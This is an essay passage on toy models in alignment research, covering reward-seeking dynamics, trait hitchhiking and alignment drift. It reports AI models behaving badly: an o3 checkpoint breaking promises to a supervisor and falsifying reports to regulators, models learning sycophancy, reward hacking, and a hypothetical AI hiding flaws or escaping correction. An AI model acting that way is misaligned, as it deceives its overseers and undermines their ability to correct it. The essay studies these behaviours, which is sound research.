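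Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, questions the assumption, built into both the toy model and sparse autoencoders, that each feature is a direction and that its strength is how far the activations extend in that direction. Hewitt trained a single vector that made a language model perform four different tasks when added to its activations at four different strengths. If a direction had one meaning, adding more of the vector should have produced more of the same behaviour.

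### From the model to the research programme

None of this shows a mistake in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Two rare features do fit on one line, and anyone can train the network and check. The paper is a possibility result, and the dispute is about three further claims that many researchers came to accept:

- Large networks overlap unrelated features in their neurons.
- This overlap is why so many neurons look polysemantic.
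- Researchers therefore have to translate a network into other features before they can study it.

Polysemantic neurons are weak evidence for superposition because they can have other causes, as *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains. Suppose two features have values x₁ and x₂, and two neurons have activations x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. Both neurons respond to both features, but there are as many neurons as features, and each feature can be recovered exactly by adding or subtracting the activations and halving the result. Polysemantic neurons could also result from the architectural faults or crude tools that Cammarata raised. The toy model made superposition a credible explanation, but it couldn't show that superposition was more likely than these alternatives.

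Researchers could test the explanation directly by training language models of different widths on the same text. If superposition explains polysemantic neurons, neurons in narrower models should combine more unrelated concepts. If Cammarata is right, they should instead cover broader but still coherent concepts, as in his image networks.

Sparse autoencoders can be useful even if the theory that inspired them is wrong. A fair test of their usefulness would compare their features with neurons and random directions on the same tasks in the same model, such as finding a hidden behaviour deliberately trained into it. Shone and Dunlap (2026) began such comparisons in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. Neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. They needed no training, but they usually detected harmful text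 less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Even if neurons prove to be the better unit for interpreting models, the researchers who turned away from them may have chosen reasonably given the models and tools they had. In the one-layer model that Anthropic studied in 2023, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. Someone could test this now by giving that model to AI agents like those Tigges and colleagues used. If the agents can describe its neurons well enough to predict their activations, the neurons were readable, though perhaps not with the tools of 2023. If they can't, sparse autoencoders were a sensible response to that model, and the mistake was to assume that later models would be like it.

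## Can a small model of training be tested in training? How traits are selected

Interpretability researchers study what training has produced. A small mathematical model of training is meant to explain why training makes one trait common and another rare, and researchers can test its predictions quickly.

Much of this work concerns reward-seeking, which means reasoning about what will be rewarded and acting on it. People often confuse it with reward hacking, which means scoring well in unintended ways. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) separates the two with an example. A model could pass its unit tests by hard-coding the answers, but it writes proper code because it reasons that a grader would probably notice. That model is reward-seeking without reward hacking. The boat that scored well by going in circles was reward hacking, but it had no concept of a grader and so wasn't reward-seeking.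 A reward-seeker may behave well only when it expects someone to check, so good test results are weak evidence that it is safe.

### A race between two strategies

*Physics of RL* sorts a model's attempts at a task into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that don't. Three numbers between 0 and 1 describe each environment, or type of training task:

- p is the probability that the model reasons about reward.
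- g is its average reward when it does.
- h is its average reward when it doesn't, and relies on habits that work in that environment.

The expected reward is p·g + (1 − p)·h, and g − h is called the skill gap. The post tracks each number through its log-odds, which for p is ln(p/(1 − p)). Suppose training moves each log-odds in proportion to how much the move would raise the expected reward. For a single environment, this gives

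rate of change of the log-odds of p = p(1 − p)(g − h)

rate of change of the log-odds of g = a·p·g(1 − g)

rate of change of the log-odds of h = b·(1 − p)·h(1 − h)

Reward-seeking spreads as long as it earns more reward than habit does, but it spreads slowly at first because a model that rarely tries a strategy is rarely rewarded for it. Each skill improves in proportion to how often the model uses it, at a rate set by the constants a and b, which the post calls learnabilities.

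When a model trains in several environments, what it learns in one can transfer to others. A habit of checking a particular file may help with only one type of task, while a habit of considering what the grader rewards could help with all of them.

Suppose that a model reasons about reward in one attempt in 1,000, and that these attempts earn 0.5 on average, while attempts made from habit earn 0.1. Let a and b be 1, let the tendency to reason about reward transfer fully between environments, and let skills not transfer at all. The table shows what the equations predict if developers divide 4,000 units of training equally among the environments.

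| Number of environments | Share of attempts that involve reasoning about reward |
|---|---|
| 20 | Falls from 0.1% to 0.04% |
| 200 | Rises to 0.34%, then falls to 0.19% |
| 400 | Passes 50% after about 2,800 units and takes over |
| 4,000 | Passes 50% after about 2,500 units and takes over |

With 20 environments, the model practises each one so much that its habits soon earn more than reward-seeking. With 400, each habit gets little practice, while every environment strengthens the same tendency to think about reward. Reward-seeking takes over above about 285 environments. If the model initially reasoned about reward in one attempt in 10,000, reward-seeking wouldn't take over within 4,000 units of training, however many environments there were. With 40,000 units, it would take over above about 2,800 environments.

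*Physics of RL* reports a scaling law of this kind, in which the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training has to be before it dominates. The relationship is close to linear on log-log axes. But in the post's version, adding environments also increases the total amount of learning, because their effects on the shared tendency add up. The table avoids this by keeping the total fixed.

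### How much depends on the equations

The equations resemble the replicator equation of evolutionary biology, in which a type becomes more common if it does better than average. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) starts from the rule that updates a language model during training and derives a similar equation for the probability of a given response. The change in that probability is proportional to its current value multiplied by the combined effect of what the model learns from all its responses, plus random noise. The difficulty is that this effect depends on how strongly learning from one response changes the probability of another, which is determined by the network and changes as it learns.

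Replacing the toy model's first equation with the classic replicator equation would change the threshold but not the direction of the prediction. The log-odds of p would then change at the rate g − h, without the factor p(1 − p), so rare strategies would spread much faster. With the same starting values, two or three environments would be enough for reward-seeking to take over.

A model's starting point matters more when rare strategies spread slowly. Geodesic, which studies the properties a model has before heavy reinforcement learning begins, illustrates these "rich-get-richer" dynamics with another small mathematical model in *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*. In *Puria's Shortform*, Puria (2026) applies the framework from *Physics of RL* to training methods, asking whether a change in training alters a model's actions or the motivations behind them.

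*Physics of RL* calls several of its assumptions strong and unrealistic. It sorts every attempt into two kinds, treats reward-seeking as a single quantity, and adds up transfer from different environments. It also assumes that getting better at a task by habit doesn't help a reward-seeker do the task. But a model that has learned to program can presumably use that skill whatever its motives. The post notes that allowing for this would make reward-seeking more likely to win out.

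A more serious problem is that reward-seeking is the only general strategy in the model. A commenter on the post points out that arithmetic also generalises well and isn't reward-seeking. Careful reasoning and a wish to do what the user asked could also be useful in every environment. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is one of a family of motivations that training could favour equally. The equations would give the same result if p stood for any of these. They therefore support the claim that varied training favours general strategies, but not that it favours reward-seeking over the others.

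The post doesn't propose testing the model on existing training runs, where isolating each assumption would be hopelessly difficult. It proposes experiments in which researchers control the important quantities:

1. Choose environments where reasoning about reward helps, and train a language model to do it often enough for reinforcement learning to find it.
2. Train on one environment at a time. Check whether reward-seeking spreads along the predicted S-shaped curve and whether a larger skill gap makes it spread faster.
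3. Measure how much the tendency and the skills transfer to environments that were not part of the training.
4. Train on several environments together, and check whether reward-seeking can now win from a lower starting probability.

The second and fourth steps could show that the model is wrong. Its central prediction would fail if varied training did not make reward-seeking spread more easily, despite a skill gap and good transfer.

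### The Price equation

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) assumes much less about how training works. It examines how the average level of any trait changes in one training step. Let s be the amount of the trait in an output, and let ω be the output's probability after the step divided by its probability before.

The new average is the old-probability average of ω × s′, where s′ is the output's trait score after the step. Writing s′ as s + Δs, the change in the average is

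average of (ω × s) − average of s + average of (ω × Δs)

The new probabilities add up to 1, so the average of ω is 1. The first two terms are therefore the covariance of ω and s, which is positive when outputs with more of the trait tend to become more probable. This gives the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe natural selection:

change in trait = Cov(ω, s) + average of (ω × Δs)

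The first term is called selection and the second transmission.

Suppose a model has four possible answers to a question, and a training step makes the correct ones more likely. The trait of interest is flattery, which doesn't affect the reward.

| Answer | Probability before | Probability after | ω | Flattery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and flattering | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Correct and plain | 0.10 | 0.15 | 1.5 | 0 |
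| Wrong and flattering | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Wrong and plain | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0 |

The average of ω × s is 0.40 × 1.5 + 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.65. Subtracting the original level of flattery, 0.5, gives a selection term of 0.15. Flattery rises from 50% to 65% only because most of the correct answers happened to be flattering.

The transmission term is zero here because a flattering answer is flattering whichever version of the model writes it. The term matters for traits measured inside the network, since the same answer can produce different activations after an update. If the first answer's score fell from 1 to 0.9, the transmission term would be 0.60 × (−0.1) = −0.06, and the trait would rise by only 0.09.

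### An identity is not a forecast

The Price equation would fit any other training step just as well. Suppose the model had instead learned to flatter more, and the four probabilities had become 0.70, 0.05, 0.15 and 0.10. Flattery would have risen to 85%, and the covariance would have been exactly 0.35. The equation is an identity, true by the definitions of its terms, and computing ω requires knowing the new probabilities.

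Biologists have long disputed how useful the Price equation is, though many of them use it to study how altruism evolves. The evolutionary theorist Matthijs van Veelen objects that the equation holds for any set of numbers, whatever process produced them, so nobody can derive a prediction from it alone. Defenders such as Andy Gardner value this generality because it lets biologists separate selection from everything else that changes a trait, without first committing to a particular model.

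Both sides can be right, because describing a change that has happened is different from forecasting one. A forecast requires an added assumption that could be false. Plant breeders, for example, assume that the next generation inherits a fixed fraction of the parents' advantage. If that fraction is 0.4 and a farmer breeds from maize plants 10 centimetres taller than average, the next generation should be 4 centimetres taller. If it isn't, the assumption is wrong.

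The flattery example also gives a forecast if we assume that every later step triples the odds of a correct answer, as the first one did, and leaves the ratio of flattering to non-flattering correct answers unchanged. Flattery will then level off at 80%, because four fifths of the correct answers are flattering. If it reaches 95%, something other than its correlation with correctness is spreading it.

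### Trait hitchhiking

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer call it trait hitchhiking when selection changes a trait that the reward doesn't explicitly target. They compare it to an experiment that the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began in 1959. Belyaev bred silver foxes only for tameness, and within a few generations they also had floppy ears, curled tails and spotted coats.

Soubki and colleagues first simulated a simple system with 512 prompts and 16 possible responses to each. The reward depended on a hidden quality, and they made a trait more or less common among high-quality responses. As expected, the trait became more common when it was positively correlated with quality and less common when the correlation was negative.

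They then trained a real language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a hint, such as "Another person suggested D", except in one set of runs that had no hints. The hint was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run, and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. Each run had 100 updates, with 16 new questions per update and eight responses per question. They repeated each condition three times.

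To measure sycophancy, they gave the models 512 questions with wrong hints and checked whether changing the hint changed the answer.

| Hints correct in training | Runs that ended up following almost every wrong hint |
|---|---|
| No hints, 10% or 25% | 0 of 3 in each condition |
| 50% | 1 of 3 |
| 75% | 2 of 3 |
| 90% | 2 of 3 |

Averaged over the three runs, the final change calculated from the Price equation was within 0.016 of the measured change in every condition. This match was not quite guaranteed, because Soubki and colleagues estimated the covariance from a sample of responses, which could have been a poor one. The close fit shows that their method of measuring selection works, but it doesn't explain why one run at 50% became sycophantic and the other two didn't.

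The race between two strategies in *Physics of RL* suggests an explanation. Following the hint earns reward as often as the hint is right. With four options, as in the paper's example, a hint that is right 25% of the time is no better than a guess. If the hint is right 50% of the time or more, following it can earn more reward than arithmetic until the model learns to calculate, and a model that always follows hints gets no practice at calculating. Small differences early in a run could then decide which strategy wins. If this is right, a model that is already good at arithmetic should resist hints that are right 75% of the time, which the Price equation alone doesn't imply.

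On this account, following a hint that is usually right helps a model give the correct answer. That makes it less like a fox's floppy ears, which did nothing to make the fox tame, than the name "hitchhiking" suggests. A developer could discourage hint-following by making the hints unreliable, but a trait that is merely correlated with good answers might need a different remedy.

In the last experiment, Soubki and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-2B-Base on school mathematics problems for 20 steps and tracked features from a sparse autoencoder. Out of 32,768 features, they chose five that correlated positively with reward at the start, five that correlated negatively, and five with almost no correlation. They trained only the layers above the one they were measuring, which forced the transmission term to be zero. Across three runs, the predicted and measured changes at each step correlated at 0.98.

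Features that correlated with high reward at the start generally became stronger, and those that correlated with low reward generally became weaker. This is the more informative result because correlations can change during training, so the initial ones might not have predicted the direction of change. They were less useful for predicting how far a feature would move. Most of the change happened in the first three to five steps, although the model kept improving at mathematics after that.

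Soubki and colleagues describe the equation as an accounting mechanism and say that forecasting a whole training run would require further assumptions. They also suggest reducing the reward when an output shows an unwanted trait. The trait detector would then be another imperfect measure that the model could learn to exploit.

### Trait Selection Decomposition

The selection term gives the total effect of selection on a trait, but a developer who wants to prevent a bad trait needs to know what caused it. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for finding the cause. The framework quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that researchers can test arguments that have mostly been qualitative. Teun van der Weij and six co-authors, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research,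 verified it empirically on different training pipelines and models.

*Physics of RL* predicts that varied training favours reward-seeking, and measurements of this kind could help test that prediction. The most useful test for developers would hold the total amount of training fixed, as in the table of 4,000 training units, because a company with a fixed budget has to decide how many kinds of task to spend it on.

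Showing that a decomposition accounts for the changes in a run doesn't test this prediction. A direct test would be to train copies of the same model with equal computing power on 10, 100 or 1,000 kinds of task, then measure reward-seeking in each copy, along with a harmless general strategy such as checking one's work. If the harmless strategy became more common as the kinds of task increased but reward-seeking didn't, the toy model could still be right about general strategies, but variety would be less of a danger.

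### Reward-seeking in o3

Testing any of these predictions requires a way to measure reward-seeking. When the grader rewards helpfulness, a model whose goal is to please the grader behaves the same as one whose goal is to help the user. Asking the model about its grader doesn't work well either, because the model may recognise the question as a test.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) instead changed what models believed. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. The first copy's documents described a grader that prefers double quotation marks in code and users who prefer single ones. The second copy's documents reversed these preferences. If the first copy then uses double quotation marks more often than the second, the model is following the grader's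 preference over the users'.

Researchers tried the method on models they had deliberately trained to please the grader, the user or OpenAI's leadership. It usually identified which of the three a model had been trained to please, but the model trained to please users slightly favored the grader on three of the four tests.

They then applied it to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones did. Preferences between users, leadership and a fictional EU law changed much less. The increase was clear on some tests, but the evidence was mixed on two of the four main ones.

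Another experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then needed that tool to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise, with each figure based on about 300 attempts.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

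The 87% is close to how often the late checkpoint broke its promise before it saw any of the documents. So believing that the grader wanted the task finished hardly changed the model's behaviour, while believing that the grader wanted honesty made it mostly honest. This is alarming in that the model's honesty seems to depend on what it thinks earns reward. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, showed a similar pattern.

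Højmark and colleagues considered other explanations, such as later checkpoints being better at absorbing the documents, and found none that adequately explained the change. The result is good evidence that reward-seeking increased during this run. It is much weaker evidence for the small models, because the experiment followed one run over time and didn't vary the number of environments, measure the skill gap, or measure how well reward-seeking transfers. Any theory in which reinforcement learning gradually teaches a model about its grader would predict the same increase.

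### The attempt on Olmo 3

In December 2026 a participant in a course for alignment researchers tried to reproduce the effect on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers had published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with automatically checkable answers. The effect didn't appear (vigji, 2026, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*).

This result counts against the idea that reinforcement learning of this kind always produces measurable reward-seeking, and is a reason to be cautious about Meinke's statement that models are now "pretty convergently" reward-seeking. It doesn't refute the finding about o3, a different model with different training. The measurement might have failed, though. Højmark and colleagues found that models sometimes don't recall the invented documents during a task, so a model could be reward-seeking and still show no gap.

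The toy model can fit both results too easily. Without independent measurements, someone could protect it from the evidence just by saying that o3's training was varied enough to cross the threshold and Olmo's wasn't. Olmo is a good model to measure because its early checkpoints are public. Researchers could estimate how often an early version reasons about reward, whether this helps it score better, and how well the tendency transfers between tasks. They could then calculate whether reward-seeking should spread, and publish the answer before repeating the training.

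## Tests for trusting a small model, applied to an equation for alignment drift

Researchers can check a prediction about a training run within weeks, but many small models predict nothing that can be checked so soon, so readers have to judge them in other ways. Philosophers of science have long argued about whether agreement between different models is evidence, and whether an almost correct model gives almost correct forecasts.

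### When several models agree

In 1966 the biologist Richard Levins advised modellers to study each problem with several models, each simplified in a different way. If the models all lead to the same result, that result probably doesn't depend on any one simplification. "Our truth is the intersection of independent lies," he wrote. This method is called robustness analysis.

Weisberg (2005), in *Robustness Analysis*, illustrates it with the standard predator-prey model, where V is the number of prey and P is the number of predators.

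rate of change of V = rV − aVP

rate of change of P = abVP − mP

Here r is the growth rate of the prey without predators, m is the death rate of the predators, a is how readily they catch prey, and b is how many new predators each captured prey supports. Over time the predator population averages P = r/a and the prey population averages V = m/(ab). A pesticide that kills both species lowers r and raises m. If r and m are both 0.5 and the pesticide changes them to 0.4 and 0.6, the average number of predators falls by 20% and the average number of prey rises by 20%. Spraying a crop can therefore leave more of the insects that eat it, a result called the Volterra principle.

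The model also predicts that the two populations will oscillate forever, but that prediction fails if a modeller limits the prey's food supply even slightly. The Volterra principle still holds after this change, and also when the model limits how much each predator can eat. Weisberg recommends finding the structure that produces such a shared result, stating the link between structure and result as a claim about real populations, and then looking for conditions that break the link. The Volterra principle holds if the prey's growth rate mostly controls the number of predators and the predators' death rate mostly controls the number of prey.

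Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that agreement among models guarantees a true conclusion only if at least one of the models is true, and modellers usually know that all of theirs are false. Levins replied that he had never meant agreement to replace observation, which guides the choice of the models' common core and later tests its predictions. Weisberg answers that robustness analysis identifies a conditional statement, so anyone who applies that statement to a real population still has to show that the condition holds there and that nothing else interferes.

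In *Buyer beware* (2011), Jay Odenbaugh and Anna Alexandrova renewed the attack, arguing that some false assumptions always remain and that models are rarely independent of one another. One of their examples is a theorem that different kinds of auction bring the seller the same revenue on average. The theorem still holds under many changes to its assumptions, but it fails under a realistic change, which is to let bidders' valuations depend on one another. In *Robustness analysis disclaimer* (2012), Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni replied that no model could replace all its false assumptions. They claimed only that varying an assumption reduces the worry about that assumption, provided the shared core is reasonably realistic. They thought the auction theorem supported them, because changing its assumptions revealed the one that mattered.

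Harris (2021), in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, explains why agreement among models can't be trusted in the same way as agreement among bathroom scales. If several scales from different manufacturers all show 300 pounds, the person standing on them almost certainly weighs 300 pounds, because the person's weight causes each reading. Nothing similar connects the real world to the conclusions of several models, and they may agree only because their builders made the same assumption.

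Changing a model's assumptions is therefore better for showing that a result is fragile than for proving that it is robust. Ecologists learned a great deal when adding predators and prey changed May's limit on the size of ecosystems, but they would have learned much less from ten more models with randomly chosen interactions.

### When a model is almost right

Someone might accept that a model is false but expect its forecasts to be close if its equations are close. Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014), in *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, test this hope on an imaginary pond of fish. Let x be the density of fish as a fraction of the maximum. A forecaster believes that next week's density will be

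4x(1 − x)

The true rule in the example mixes 90% of this formula with 10% of a slightly different one. Over a single week, the true rule and the formula never differ by more than 0.005. Frigg and colleagues ran both from the same 1,024 starting densities, all close together. After four weeks the two sets of results still overlapped fairly well, but after eight weeks they hardly overlapped.

Small differences in this equation roughly double each week on average, so an error of 0.005 can grow to more than half the range within seven more weeks. An error in the starting density grows in the same way, which is the butterfly effect. A forecaster with the right equation can allow for an error in the starting density by giving probabilities. With a slightly wrong equation, those probabilities are wrong, and the forecaster in the example ends up confident about densities that don't occur. Frigg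 and colleagues call this the hawkmoth effect.

In *An Antidote for Hawkmoths* (2017), Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg accept that such failures sometimes happen but question how common they are. A model counts as structurally unstable if even one nearby model behaves differently, so instability is little evidence of how most nearby models behave. They consider the pond an unusual case and recommend judging each model separately. Frigg and Smith reject these criticisms in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths* (2022). The dispute is mostly about climate models, whose nearby alternatives are hard to check. A single equation is easier to check, because anyone can add a small error and see what changes.

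### Six questions to ask

These arguments, together with the cases from malaria to machine learning, suggest six questions about any small model:

1. Is the claim that something can happen, that it follows under certain conditions, or that it will happen?
2. Which assumption produces the conclusion?
3. Does an equally plausible rival model reverse it?
4. Can anyone measure the quantities that decide the outcome?
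5. Do the parts of the model behave like the things they stand for?
6. Did the model predict anything before people knew the answer?

A model can show that something is possible with little more than correct mathematics and assumptions that could be true, but a forecast requires good answers to all six questions. The fifth question follows Pfleiderer's advice to compare a model's assumptions with what people already know before applying its conclusions.

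### The drift equation

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* argues that keeping AI aligned is a continuing job, like maintaining a bridge. Its equation is

rate of change of τ = T − τ(T + ηΔm)

- τ (tau) is alignment, from 0 to 1.
- T is the share of human time that goes into steering AI and checking its work.
- Δm is the "measurability gap": the share of tasks that AI can do more cheaply than people, minus the share of tasks whose results people can afford to check. The equation treats a negative gap as zero.
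- η (eta) is how strongly the gap erodes alignment.

The right-hand side equals T(1 − τ) − ηΔm·τ, where the first term represents repair by people and the second represents drift. With T at 0.2 and ηΔm at 0.05, alignment settles at 0.2/0.25, or 0.8. After a disturbance, the gap to 0.8 halves in about 2.8 units of time. If oversight stops, so that T is 0, alignment decays towards zero with a half-life of about 14 units.

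**What kind of claim is it?** Catalini, Hui and Wu prove these conditional results. But their abstract also describes today's reliance on human oversight as "dynamically unstable", which is a claim about the world. The equation's fixed point is stable, but they argue that it will move down because AI will take over more tasks while people become worse at checking them. Junior staff become experts through routine work, which AI is replacing. In the paper's simplest version, halving the time people spend practising eventually halves their expertise, which doubles the cost of checking.

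Each of these steps needs its own evidence, and even together they don't imply a collapse. The gap can't exceed 1, so drift can't exceed η. If η is 0.1 and T stays at 0.2, alignment never settles below 0.67, even when AI can do every task and people can check none. It can settle lower only with less oversight or a larger η. Catalini, Hui and Wu expect η to rise sharply if companies use AI to check AI, because both systems may have the same blind spots. If η rose tenfold in the original example, alignment would settle at 0.29, but they don't estimate the size of the increase.

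**Which assumption produces the conclusion?** In this equation, only human time, T, raises alignment, so when T is zero nothing opposes drift and alignment declines. It would still fall towards zero if drift were proportional to τ² or if extra oversight brought diminishing returns. A modeller could build ten such variants that all agree, but only because they all assume that nothing except human time raises alignment.

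The hawkmoth effect poses little risk to the equation, because an error of 0.005 in the rate of change would lower the fixed point only from 0.80 to 0.78. Leaving out a whole process could cause a much larger error.

**Do its parts behave like the things they stand for?** The gap is a difference between two totals, so it doesn't show whether people can check the tasks AI does. Suppose AI can cheaply do half of all tasks and people can afford to check only the other half. The gap is then zero, so in the equation any positive amount of oversight eventually brings alignment to 1, even though nobody can check anything AI does. Catalini, Hui and Wu acknowledge that the danger comes from tasks AI can do and people can't check. They use the gap as a rough gauge for situations where AI's abilities grow faster than people's ability to check.

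A single number for alignment is also crude. A system might become more honest but less willing to accept shutdown, and the equation can't represent this.

**Can anyone measure the quantities?** Companies could count the hours their staff spend on oversight and estimate what checking costs. Measuring τ is much harder. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) made one attempt in *SAHOO*, using an index of "goal drift" that combines changes in the meaning, wording, structure and statistical distribution of a model's outputs. They ran the open model Qwen3-8B through up to 20 cycles of self-improvement on 189 tasks in programming, mathematics and truthfulness. The average index rose at first and levelled off within three to five cycles, below the limit of 0.44 they had set using a small sample of tasks.

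Alignment settling at a fixed point is only one possible explanation for this result. The software stopped work on a task when the index passed the limit, which could have removed the worst cases from later averages. Better answers also differ from the original ones, so a rising index doesn't necessarily mean worse alignment. The paper gives inconsistent figures for the share of tasks that converged, 27.5% in one place and 91.5% in another. The safeguards were on throughout, so the experiment can't show what happens without oversight.

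**Did it predict anything?** The curves in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* use illustrative numbers, and the equation's unit of time has no fixed length, so a half-life of 14 units could mean 14 weeks or 14 years. But the equation makes one prediction that researchers could test without knowing the unit. If oversight stops and the gap stays constant, alignment should fall by the same proportion in each equal period, whether it starts high or low.

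### Two rival equations

The paper itself contains a rival. An earlier equation in it includes "inherited alignment", which AI systems acquire by learning from human writing and expert feedback. This keeps flowing in even if nobody works on safety:

rate of change of τ = safety effort + inherited alignment − ηΔm

In the alternative equation, with no safety effort and drift of 0.05, alignment rises to its maximum if the inflow is 0.06 and falls to zero if it is 0.04. In the main equation, inherited alignment affects only the starting value, and its influence fades. The conclusion that alignment can't last without oversight therefore depends on which of the paper's two equations is used.

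Two further rivals, invented here as illustrations, allow an AI system to help maintain its own alignment. Both describe what happens without human oversight. In the first, the system corrects itself at a rate k and drifts at a rate d:

rate of change of τ = kτ(1 − τ) − dτ

An aligned system might do this by pointing out flaws in its training data or by helping to train a better successor. A more aligned system helps more but has less left to correct. This gives the simple infection equation with alignment in place of disease, so if k is greater than d, alignment settles at 1 − d/k from any starting level above zero.

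The other rival has a threshold, c:

rate of change of τ = kτ(1 − τ)(τ − c)

The system's influence on its own development raises its alignment to 1 if alignment starts above c and lowers it to 0 if alignment starts below c. Both endpoints are stable, and c separates their basins of attraction.

The table shows alignment after 50 units of time without oversight. Drift is 0.05 in the first two rows, k is 0.25 in the last two, and c is 0.4.

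| Equation | Starting from 0.2 | Starting from 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Drift equation | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Self-correction | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Threshold | Below 0.01 | Almost 1 |

The three equations imply different policies. In the drift equation, people have to continue oversight forever. With self-correction, they could eventually stop, provided they keep k above d. With a threshold, a temporary effort can have a permanent effect if it lifts the system above c, so oversight is most valuable early.

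A company couldn't choose between the first two just by watching a system under normal oversight. If alignment stayed at 0.8, human overseers might be holding it there, or the system might be correcting itself without their help.

### Is corrigibility a basin of attraction?

The threshold equation is a simple version of an argument by Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop training on human feedback. A corrigible AI lets people correct it or shut it down, and helps them do so. In a 2017 essay, *Corrigibility*, Christiano argued that this behaviour has a broad basin of attraction, meaning that an AI that starts out roughly corrigible will tend to become more so. He reasoned that an AI that wants to do what its overseers prefer will notice that they prefer it to be corrigible, so it will help them find and repair its remaining flaws and try to build successors that do the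 same.

If this is right, developers only have to describe human values well enough for the AI to help with the rest. In the equation, a broad basin means a low c. If c were 0.1 instead of 0.4, the system that starts at 0.2 would recover to 0.98 after 50 units of time.

Yudkowsky has long argued the opposite, that agents tend to be pulled away from corrigibility. An agent that pursues a goal usually has a reason to prevent people from changing that goal, so corrigibility conflicts with how such agents reason. He thinks an almost corrigible AI might use its intelligence to escape the remaining constraints. The power-seeking theorems give this some support, but only for agents that care about long-run outcomes.

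An AI could also be wrong about what its overseers want. If it believed they wanted to feel satisfied with its work, it would try to help them partly by hiding flaws that might worry them. The better it became at helping, the harder the mistake would be to find. Carey's example of a sign error has the same structure, because the fault affects the part of the system that is supposed to respond to correction. Christiano's argument works for flaws that the AI can recognise as flaws or that people can still detect.

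The single number τ also can't represent a basin that is broad in one direction and narrow in another. If a system has to be close enough in each of 100 independent respects, and has a 99% chance of succeeding in each, it has only a 37% chance of being inside the basin. Defenders can answer that the respects aren't independent because a general wish to help would improve many of them at once, but that is an empirical claim about how networks learn.

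The boundary might also move. A system at 0.6 is safely inside the basin when c is 0.4, but outside it if c rises to 0.7 as the system becomes more capable and gains more ways to avoid correction. Unlike the drift equation, the threshold equation is also sensitive to small errors near the boundary. Subtracting 0.005 from the rate of change moves the boundary from 0.40 to about 0.48.

These objections limit the argument to showing that a basin is possible, without showing that it is narrow. Researchers would have to measure its width. Many current systems accept correction, but developers keep retraining them, so their behavior doesn't reveal how wide the basin is.

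### A measurement that would choose between them

The three equations differ in the direction of change they predict when oversight stops. To test them, researchers could train copies of one open model to accept correction in, say, 20%, 50% and 80% of test cases. Each copy would then write and select the training data for its successor, and so on for several generations, without human checks. After each generation, the researchers would run the same tests, which the models could not see or change.

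If acceptance of correction fell from every starting point, the drift equation would fit best. If copies that started at different levels converged on the same level above zero, that would support self-correction. If copies that started high rose and those that started low fell, there would be a threshold between them, and researchers could locate it by testing more starting points in that range.

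A decline from every starting point could also mean that self-correction exists but is weaker than drift. The proportional rate of decline would distinguish these explanations. Alignment falls at the same proportional rate at every level in the drift equation, but with weak self-correction the rate is slower at low levels, where more remains to be corrected.

The experiment would need a comparison group trained on random samples of what each copy writes, because model collapse could look like drift. The tests would also have to catch models that accept correction only because they expect a reward for it, just as the late checkpoint of o3 seemed to be honest only because it expected a reward. Some tests should therefore lead the model to believe that resisting correction would score better.

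A result from small models would cover one trait at one level of capability. Repeating the experiment on larger models would show whether c changes with capability. If c rose steadily, a system well inside the basin today could be outside it a few generations later, even with the same training.
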